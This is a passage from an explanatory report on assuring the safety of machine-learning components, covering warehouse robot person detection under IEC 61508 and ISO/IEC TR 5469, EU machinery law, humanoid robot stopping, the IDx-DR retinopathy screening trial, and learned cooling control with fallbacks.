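The robot can also slow down first. At 0.5 metres per second, the same formula gives a separation of 2.7 metres. But the robot has to reach the lower speed before the person is that close, and the two approach each other by 3.3 metres while it reacts and slows down. The detector therefore has to work at 6 metres, a metre farther than if the robot simply stopped. Slowing down lets the robot keep working while people pass 3 or 4 metres away.

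If a storage rack hides people until they are 2 metres away, the robot would have to slow to less than 10 centimetres a second to pass it. In practice, someone would move the rack or separate the walkway from the robot's route, and no improvement to the detector would remove the need for that.

The depth network can fail even when every person is detected. If it overestimates every distance by 20%, the robot doesn't start to react until the person is 4.1 metres away, and the 20 centimetres allowed for measurement error cover only about a quarter of the overestimate.

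### What a safety integrity level measures

IEC 61508 is the base standard for electronic safety functions in industry. *AI at work* (2021) describes how more specific standards derive from it, including IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machines. IEC (2026) published the current edition of IEC 62061 in March. Engineers rate the hazard, much as carmakers do to set an ASIL, and use the rating to determine a safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on the risk, so it is the same whether a laser scanner or a neural network detects people.

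For a function that works continuously or has to act often, IEC 61508 sets these limits:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | For one machine running non-stop | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 years | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | One in 114 years | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,140 years | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,400 years | 300 million |

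(Functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, have limits on the probability of failure on demand instead.) The last column applies the rule of three, which the standard does not require. Standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks have typically required about SIL 2 for this kind of function, which matches the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

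A large operator could collect three million hours in six months with a thousand robots that each run 6,000 hours a year. However, somebody has to notice every failure. A robot that fails to detect a person doesn't record the failure, and most people step aside before they are hit. Counting only collisions would therefore make the detector look much better than it is.

If people come within 5 metres of the robot ten times an hour, SIL 2 allows the detector to miss at most one approach in 10 million. A detector that missed one in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows.

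IEC 61508, however, applies these rates to random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay. If a network misses a crouching worker while everything functions as designed, the failure is systematic. The standard sets no rate for systematic failures. It requires development methods that suit the level and grades the result as *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4. A manufacturer could therefore calculate a SIL 2 failure rate for the camera, computer and brakes that leaves out the most likely cause of hitting somebody. Pai's approach for aircraft avoids this omission by giving the learned component its own target failure rate.

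### The advice against AI from SIL 2 upwards

The software part of IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) grades development techniques, including "artificial intelligence – fault correction", from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" for each safety integrity level (SIL). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for the chip manufacturer, the standard has no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at every higher level.

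The entry covers only AI that corrects faults in the safety system itself, for example by choosing a repair after part of the system has failed, although the post presents it as advice about AI in general. Read literally, the entry doesn't apply to a network that detects people, because such a network doesn't correct faults. The "not recommended" rating also still lets developers use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. Another part of the same standard is more favourable and states that AI could efficiently support supervision in a system with diverse channels.

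The engineer objects that AI is too complex, since safety engineers prefer designs simple enough to inspect for errors. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, says that developers build networks with methods very different from those in the conventional standards. They therefore can't show compliance in the usual way and need alternative safety arguments. The IET recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

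The final vote on the general and software parts of the third edition of IEC 61508 is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC (2026), the general part classes AI as a software technology and clarifies how the scope treats it, but refers readers to outside guidance. The new edition will therefore not give engineers a complete method for assuring a neural network.

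Some changes to the software part should still matter to them. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for software tools used during development and for repeating tests after a change, which retraining would presumably trigger. The part also absorbs an earlier specification on reusing existing software, which could include the libraries that networks run on. It will have a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this term meant conventional programs that engineers tailor with configuration data, and it is unclear from the list of changes whether the new annex extends to learned components.

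### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure it

The outside guidance so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it provides information but does not impose requirements. ISO and IEC note that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

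The report first sorts AI into *usage levels* by how it relates to the safety function. The last column applies these levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The depth network whose output triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system but does not make its decisions | A network that checks the camera lens for dirt |
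| B1 | A development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes the stopping rule |
| B2 | A development tool, for a function that cannot | A program that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network that counts parcels on another computer |

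Developers must finish training the AI before they release the system, except at Level D, where the AI may keep learning in service.

The *technology class* describes how far engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. A learned function can be in Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse its parameters after training. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify further methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no suitable methods are known, so the table in TR 5469 gives a way to use Class III technology only at level D.

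One robot can contain components from several classes. Engineers can review the C++ libraries that run the network as they would any other software, so the libraries are in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the depth network in the example Level A1 and Class II. The level is clear because the network's output can trigger the stop, or fail to trigger it, without anyone's approval. The class is more doubtful because the Bureau assigns it on the grounds that methods can be listed for every property the network must have, before anyone has applied those methods to a real network. The properties include robustness to disturbed images and good performance in a warehouse unlike the one in the training images, and the Bureau asks how developers would demonstrate each one. For verifiability, it suggests measures at the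 level of pixels, images, sequences and data sets, along with test plans and independent reviews, but it sets no thresholds.

In an image that has 640 by 480 pixels and covers 90 degrees from side to side, a person standing 5 metres away takes up about 1.1% of the pixels. A network with the correct depth for 98.8% of the pixels could therefore be wrong about every pixel of that person. As with Hawkins's stop signs, it is better to count whole encounters and measure how often the network triggers a stop in time when somebody approaches.

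Developers also have to specify what counts as a person. TR 5469 uses the example of a pedestrian in a wheelchair to show how hard it is to list every case. Two standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, avoid listing cases by dividing detection into simpler functions, such as requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a tolerance. This works for any sensor technology. For a laser scanner, the simpler function is close to the real task, because a scanner that reliably detects a dark cylinder as thick as a leg will also detect legs. But a neural network may pass the same test and still overlook somebody kneeling behind a trolley.

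For moderately strict requirements, an annex suggests that the test data should include every pair of relevant attribute values, such as kneeling with dark clothing. Ten attributes with five values each give 1,125 pairs, but each image contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could be enough. A data set with every pair may still lack some combinations of three values, such as a worker who is kneeling, dressed in dark clothes and half hidden. The annex mentions covering triples for the strictest requirements.

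In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical uses. This is hard to reconcile with rating a Level A1 network as Class II, which assumes that suitable methods exist. It seems better to treat the rating as a plan for the project, and to move the network to Class III if the planned tests can't support the permitted failure rate.

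A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report into requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* notes that developers are to use Part 1 together with existing safety standards. The Part 1 project began in May 2024. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, so the examples are still several steps from publication.

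### A laser scanner beside the camera

A manufacturer can avoid most of these difficulties by using a conventional laser scanner for the protective stop and the network only to slow the robot or steer it away from people. The network is then at Level C, where it may reduce how often the scanner has to stop the robot, but the robot remains acceptably safe if the network fails. *AI at work* reports that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI took the same approach, referring developers to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

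A scanner measures a thin horizontal slice, usually near the floor, and can miss somebody who leans into the robot's path from a platform. It also can't tell a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. It is safer to let the network add stops but not cancel them, though operators will be tempted to let it cancel the stop when it recognises a pallet. A network that can cancel a protective stop is part of the safety function again and back at Level A1, and mistaking a kneeling worker for a pallet would be enough to cause an accident.

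### European law on learned safety components

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Both laws set essential health and safety requirements, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards to show that they meet them. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The Regulation removes this option for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and for such systems built into a machine. An independent body must take part in assessing them.

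The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the warehouse, but on a narrow reading it excludes a network with fixed weights, whose behaviour evolved only during training. That reading would exempt the detectors that TR 5469 accepts for safety functions, since TR 5469 permits no learning in service at Level A1. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because an assessor is needed mainly when nobody can inspect how the detector decides, and fixing the weights doesn't change that. A cautious manufacturer would involve an independent body in either case.

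The Regulation also adds requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. These control systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This data could help find unreported near misses, but if a network overlooked a person, the data won't show that person unless the camera images are kept too.

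The EU's AI Act of 2024 separately defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The depth network meets the first condition. A route planner at Level C might meet the second if a wrong route could take the robot into a crowded aisle. In a product such as a machine, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" also affects how this law applies.

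An omnibus law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Under the political agreement behind the law, reached in May 2026, AI in machinery would follow the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act's own high-risk requirements, and the Commission would add AI requirements under that Regulation. Makers of warehouse robots therefore need to prepare for January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation begins to apply.

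### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Some robots, such as those with two legs, have no safe state without power because they fall over. Suppose a two-legged robot is 1.7 metres tall and its joints lock when it loses power, so that it topples like a pole. From a lean of five degrees, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at 7 metres per second. A person can walk almost 2 metres in that time, so someone walking towards the robot would have to be about 3.7 metres away when the power goes off to be sure of staying clear.

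In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather names falling as the first safety concern for humanoid robots. Existing standards were written for other machines. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

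ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. ISO defines its subject as robots with *actively controlled stability*, which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels can also be included. The standard applies to workplaces with restricted or no public access, and it covers foreseeable misuse. A second part on integrating such robots into a workplace is to follow. According to DIN, work on a European version began in January 2026. By June, the international text had reached the committee-draft stage.

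The published scope identifies the lack of a passive safe state but does not specify how a robot must stop. While the committee is reviewing the draft, its stopping requirements can still change. The options can be worked out from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which has three categories of stop:

| Stop category | What the machine does | Effect on a two-legged robot |
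|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to the motors at once | It falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | It stays down safely if it has first sat or knelt in a stable position |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | It stands for as long as its balance control works |

For the wheeled warehouse robot, each of these stops leaves the robot standing still. For a walking robot, a category 1 stop seems the best default, because the robot's final position doesn't depend on software. But the robot needs power and working balance control until it is on the ground, and it could crush the foot of someone beside it on the way down. If a person is that close, standing still may be safer at first. The right choice depends on knowing where the person is, as it did in the Cruise accident.

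Balance control therefore becomes part of the safety function. If it is a trained network, as in many recent walking robots, it is at Level A1, like the depth network. To claim SIL 2 from operating experience alone, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous fall. Such a record is much harder to achieve for balance control than for a detector, because a robot can lose its balance on an oily floor or after a push even if nobody is near and every sensor works.

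A controlled stop also can't help if the battery or a leg motor fails. The manufacturer then has to add a reserve supply, use joints that slow the collapse, or keep people out of reach. Adding the robot's height increases the earlier separation distance from 5 metres to almost 7, more than many factory aisles allow. Prather proposes that bodies such as ASTM, IEEE and NIST define how to measure stability, and that ISO and its American counterpart ANSI set out how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable or somebody unexpectedly comes into contact with it.

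The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, for example by remote control. The standard could therefore cover a machine when it walks by itself but not when an operator steers it, although the impact of a fall is the same.

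## Automated diagnosis of diabetic eye disease

Software that diagnoses disease from a photograph doesn't control moving machinery, so its simplest fallback is to give no result. IDx-DR, from the American company IDx, looks for *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 it became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

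Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to a server. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, look for typical signs such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and another learned component combines their findings into one result. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that this result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

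### Indications for use

In medicine, the defined conditions are called the *indications for use*. They specify which patients a device is for and what it may be used to detect, and the label adds further limits. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets these conditions:

| Condition | Limit for IDx-DR | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms | Clinic staff, by asking and from records |
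| Disease | Retinopathy that is more than mild, including swelling at the centre of the retina | The doctor, who has to arrange other tests for other diseases |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | The clinic |
| Setting | Primary care, with trained operators | The clinic |
| Images | Sharp colour photographs of two specified parts of the retina | Partly the software |

Some of these conditions, unlike fog or low sun, can't be reliably detected from the image. A photograph doesn't show whether a doctor diagnosed retinopathy last year or whether the patient has started to see floating spots. Keeping the software within its indications therefore depends on the staff.

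Patients can easily forget that a negative result from IDx-DR covers only diabetic eye disease. FDA requires a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma, another cause of blindness. In the trial behind the authorisation, 11 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The software had worked as intended, but a patient who took the result to mean healthy eyes might skip an examination that would have found the glaucoma.

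### A missed case and a needless referral

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Like Guide 51, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It also requires manufacturers to show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the overall remaining risk, as ISO (2026) explains in the final draft of a guide to applying the standard to machine learning.

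The main hazardous situation for IDx-DR is that a patient with retinopathy goes home without a referral. In an annex to ISO 14971, the probability of harm is the product of P₁, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂, the probability that it leads to harm. A trial can measure P₁ with one visit per patient, but measuring P₂ would take years of follow-up.

FDA instead reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give more chances to find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. Both arguments have a weakness. In a separate study of repeatability, 24 people each went through the full procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same result every time. Such consistency is usually good, but it also suggests that a second test of an unchanged eye will repeat the first test's mistake, so a later screening helps mainly if the disease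 has become easier to see. The second argument is weak because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, which is the main reason for screening them in primary care.

A false positive sends a patient with healthy eyes to a specialist. This takes time and causes worry, but the FDA saw no significant risk in it, because people with diabetes are advised to see an eye specialist once a year anyway.

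*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Changing the threshold for a positive result usually raises one and lowers the other. Developers should give priority to sensitivity because a missed case does more harm than a needless referral.

FDA created a new class of device for IDx-DR and attached *special controls*, requirements that later retinal software of this type must also meet. They are listed in *Diagnostic Devices*, in the online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR). Manufacturers must analyse hazards, measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, test how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, and provide training for operators. They must not treat several images of one patient as independent without good reason, the mistake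 that made Hawkins's figure of 95% of frames unreliable. The controls set no minimum sensitivity, so FDA and each manufacturer must settle it case by case.

### The trial in ten American clinics

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final. The operators, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training.

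A certified photographer then took a second set of photographs of each participant with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina and showing depth. Three experienced readers graded these by majority vote without knowing the software's result. A scan of the retina's layers, called OCT, measured swelling. This comparison was stricter than one using an ordinary test set, in which experts label the same images that the network analyzes.

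Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the readers.

| | Software: refer | Software: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The observed sensitivity was 87.4% (173/198), and the observed specificity was 89.5% (556/621). Abràmoff and colleagues had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. Their main statistical analysis, which corrects specificity for this, gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

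The paper reports that the software exceeded the preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The specificity claim is well supported, because even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 88.3%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial could still succeed because the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. To show with the same confidence that a sensitivity of 87.2% exceeds 85%, the trial would have needed about 890 people with the disease, four and a half times as many as it had.

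More reassuringly, 24 of the 25 patients the software missed had retinopathy at the lowest level that counts as more than mild, and one had swelling near the centre of the retina. The software found all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but it missed three of the 13 cases of swelling that only the OCT scan revealed. Photographs without depth contain little sign of this swelling, so more training on the same kind of image may not help much.

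An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinics to the stricter comparison, less experienced photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A manufacturer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics.

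### One thousand patients

The first column of figures assumes that 1,000 patients get a result and that 20% of them have more than mild retinopathy. That is close to the 19% rate among trial participants, excluding those recruited for their high blood sugar. The second column assumes a clinic where only 5% have the disease.

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 174 | 44 |
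| Missed | 26 | 6 |
| Needlessly referred | 74 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 862 |
| Share of referred patients who have the disease | 70% | 33% |
| Share of cleared patients who have the disease | 3.4% | 0.7% |

If 20% of patients have the disease, one in 29 with a negative result has it. Given the confidence interval, the software could miss 18 to 36 cases. A clinic that tests fewer people with the disease will have fewer missed cases, even though the software is no better at detecting it there.

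Under ISO 14971, the software's 26 dangerous errors in 1,000 uses, far too many by aviation's standards, should be compared with what would happen to these patients without it. If half of the 200 people with retinopathy visited an eye doctor, and eye doctors found 73% of cases, 73 people would learn that they had it. The 73% is the highest of three figures for eye doctors that Abràmoff and colleagues cite from earlier studies; the other two are 33% and 34%. The software would flag 174 people. Some of them won't follow up the referral, but the benefit would disappear only if well over half didn't. FDA's conclusion that the probable benefits outweigh the risks therefore seems right for patients who would otherwise go unexamined. It is less obviously right for those who already see a specialist every year and might stop because a quicker test is available.

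### Insufficient quality as the safe failure

IDx-DR's third possible output is that the images are not good enough. Before the diagnosis, a separate algorithm checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. It works as a runtime monitor, like the one that rejects unfamiliar runway images, but a clinic has more time than an aircraft on final approach. The operator learns within seconds whether the problem is framing or quality and can retake the photographs.

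In the trial, operators had up to three attempts. If these failed, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and had up to three more. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops. In the end the software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people whom the readers could grade, or 96.1%. (FDA's summary counts 38 refusals instead of 33, which would make it 95.6%.)

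Ten of the 33 people without a result had more than mild retinopathy, so withholding a result is safe only if the clinic acts on it. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) reach a specialist, compared with 83% if it sends them home. The label instructs clinics to retest these patients at once or refer them, and warns that a patient who still has no result after the drops may have sight-threatening disease.

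The quality check can't catch the errors that matter most. All 25 missed patients had images that passed it.

Refusals also affect some patients more than others. Clouding of the lens, usually from cataracts, makes the retina harder to photograph. Among the 73 people left out of the main analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race, but their table shows that 47% of the excluded group were Black, against 28% of those analysed. A simple comparison suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 1,000 trials. The software refused only 33 of the 73, and the other 40 had no completed grade from the readers, so the figures don't show that the software refuses Black patients more often, but they are a good reason to report refusals by group.

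### Refusals in Thai clinics

Google tested a similar system in Thailand, which has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retinal specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of its use at 11 clinics and interviews with the nurses. Before the system was introduced, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer. The new system could return a result within minutes.

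The system's developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the work of Beede and colleagues. Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing images.

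The Thai figure counts images, while the American one counts patients after up to six attempts, so the difference doesn't mean that Google's network was much worse than IDx-DR. On the first attempt, 35% of the American participants failed to complete the procedure. IDx-DR's low refusal rate came largely from the retakes and the eye drops, which a busy clinic may not have time for.

If the software refused to grade one in five of the 1,000 patients above, 200 people would be sent to a specialist. If 20% of them had the disease, the other 160 would make a trip that a usable photograph might have prevented, more than twice the 74 needless referrals caused by false alarms. The 40 with the disease would need the appointment, and if half of them never went, 20 people with retinopathy would remain undiagnosed. With IDx-DR's sensitivity, the software would miss about as many among the 800 patients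 it did grade. A test of the network would not reveal the harm from refusals, because the network had made no wrong diagnosis, but they would double the number of people with undetected disease.

Developers could lower the quality threshold, but the network would then judge images on which it may be unreliable. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the threshold and the quality of images that clinics with few resources can produce, and recommend changing the surroundings as well as the system. A darker room or a better lamp would probably reduce refusals without causing more missed cases. Nurses could also send rejected images to a remote specialist, as they did before, so that only patients who need an examination have to travel.

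The network connection was another weak point, as it is for robotaxis that depend on remote staff. The system processed images on a remote server, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours. IDx-DR also needs an internet connection.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients until March 2020. Retinal specialists checked every image in case the software missed disease. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. Accuracy is a weak measure here, since a program that cleared every patient would score 95% if one in 20 had the disease. The study referred 31.5% of patients for suspected disease, unusable images or poor eyesight. A commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists as an open question whether an immediate result makes patients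 more likely to follow up a referral. This matters for safety because patients whose images the software refuses to grade still need to be examined.

### New cameras and new versions

A change of camera changes the indications for use. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial the company ran at eight clinics in 2023. Running a new trial was the right approach because the narrower view could miss damage that the old camera would have recorded, and tests on the old images could not show how often.

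Evidence for competing products is also growing. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. Some of the authors work for the system's maker. Like the IDx-DR trial, these trials compare the software with expert readers, so they can estimate P₁ but not how many patients lose sight after a missed diagnosis.

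New software versions raise a similar problem. The special controls of 2018 require a protocol that specifies the level of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, such a change requires a new submission to FDA. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan contains the planned modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

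This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner, but much depends on the test each update has to pass. A retrained network might miss more disease even as its overall accuracy rises, because it makes fewer needless referrals. The plan should therefore set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and a maximum for refusals. The test also has to be large enough. With 200 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 87% has a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points, so a fresh trial of that size could easily fail to detect a drop to 83%. That drop would mean 34 missed cases per 1,000 patients instead of 26. Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise. But if developers reuse those images for every update, they will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those particular images.

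In June, ISO (2026) published TS 24971-2, its guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The final draft adds no requirements to the standard and excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device at the start, so that test results don't influence the choice. It separates these criteria from those for acceptable risk. For IDx-DR, for example, a sensitivity of 85% is a target for the software, but whether 15 missed cases in 100 are tolerable depends on how soon somebody else will find them.

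BSI's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* also covers monitoring after a product goes on sale and *model drift*, a decline in performance as patients, cameras or habits change. In retinal screening, ordinary clinic records are a poor way to detect such a decline. Specialists examine the patients whom the software refers, so they find its false alarms, but nobody examines most of the patients it clears, and a missed case may be discovered years later or never. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a March 2026 review, cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR and notes that the maker accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians. This liability gives the company a financial reason to avoid missed cases, though it can't count those that nobody discovers.

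The final draft of the ISO guide calls human oversight "critical" for devices that act with little or no user involvement. If specialists checked every image, as in the later Thai study, they would lose most of the time the software saves them. They could instead check a random sample of the patients whom the software cleared. At 20% prevalence, 1,000 cleared patients would include about 34 with the disease, enough to reveal a large decline in sensitivity if the specialists take better images than the ones the software misread.

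## Learned control of cooling plant and hazardous processes

If a learned controller for a cooling plant performs badly, the plant can go back to the conventional program that ran it before. Google uses this fallback in its data centres, where the danger is mainly to property because overheated servers fail. Many chemical reactors also need cooling, but a reactor that loses it can explode or release toxic substances. Process plants therefore add a separate shutdown function, and a learned controller can change how reliable that function has to be.

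### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced neural networks that recommended settings for cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. Two years later the system took direct control at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions in which it has low confidence, then picks the one that uses the least energy within limits set by the operators.

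The system sends this action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before applying it. This second check can catch a software error in the cloud or a corrupted message, but a limit that nobody thought of may be missing from both lists. If the system breaks a limit, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the conventional rules at any time.

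MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the energy savings from the earlier recommendations at around 40%. Gamble and Gao report that savings under direct control rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They had deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range for safety, which may explain part of the difference between the 40% and 30% figures, although the two may not use the same baseline. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but do not report how often it broke a limit or how often the fallback took over.

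### Eighty-three limits in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system controlled the chillers, which cool the water circulating through a building, along with their pumps and cooling towers.

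The developers wrote 59 limits on the settings themselves, for example that a chiller's target temperature must not exceed 42°F. Software can always obey such limits. Another 24 concerned what the sensors would read afterwards, for example that the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). To apply these, ten neural networks predicted the highest reading in the next 15 minutes, and the controller kept an action only if

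μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ the standard deviation of the ten predictions, u the limit and α a caution factor, set to 1. With a limit of 45°F, an average of 44.5°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3°F but fails if it is 0.8°F.

This is a modest safety margin. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, an action exactly on the boundary would break the limit about one time in six. The ten networks also learned from the same data, so they can all make the same error. Luo and colleagues could accept this risk because the building managers tolerated small violations of these 24 limits.

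The limits were hard to write down. Managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, and sometimes they ruled out actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The developers and Trane then relaxed some of the limits. Relaxing comfort limits is reasonable, but relaxing limits in a hazardous plant would require a new hazard analysis.

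In early versions, the networks learned to predict energy use from the other sensor readings and ignored the control settings, because the conventional controller had nearly always used the same ones. The networks still scored well on prediction, but they had not learned how changing the settings would affect energy use. The developers discovered this by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and comparing the predicted effect with the known one.

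The conventional controller took over if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch off the learned controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before the controller could resume. The Cruise robotaxi had no similar safeguard to stop it from moving again.

Each trial lasted three months, with the two controllers alternating daily. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it broke the sensor limits about as often as the conventional one. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment ran close to capacity and a cooling failure would matter most. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons.

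The learned controller ran on alternate days, for a total of about 90 days across the two sites. Even if no dangerous upset occurred in that time, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one a month. That limit may be good enough for cooling a shopping centre, but not for controlling a reactor.

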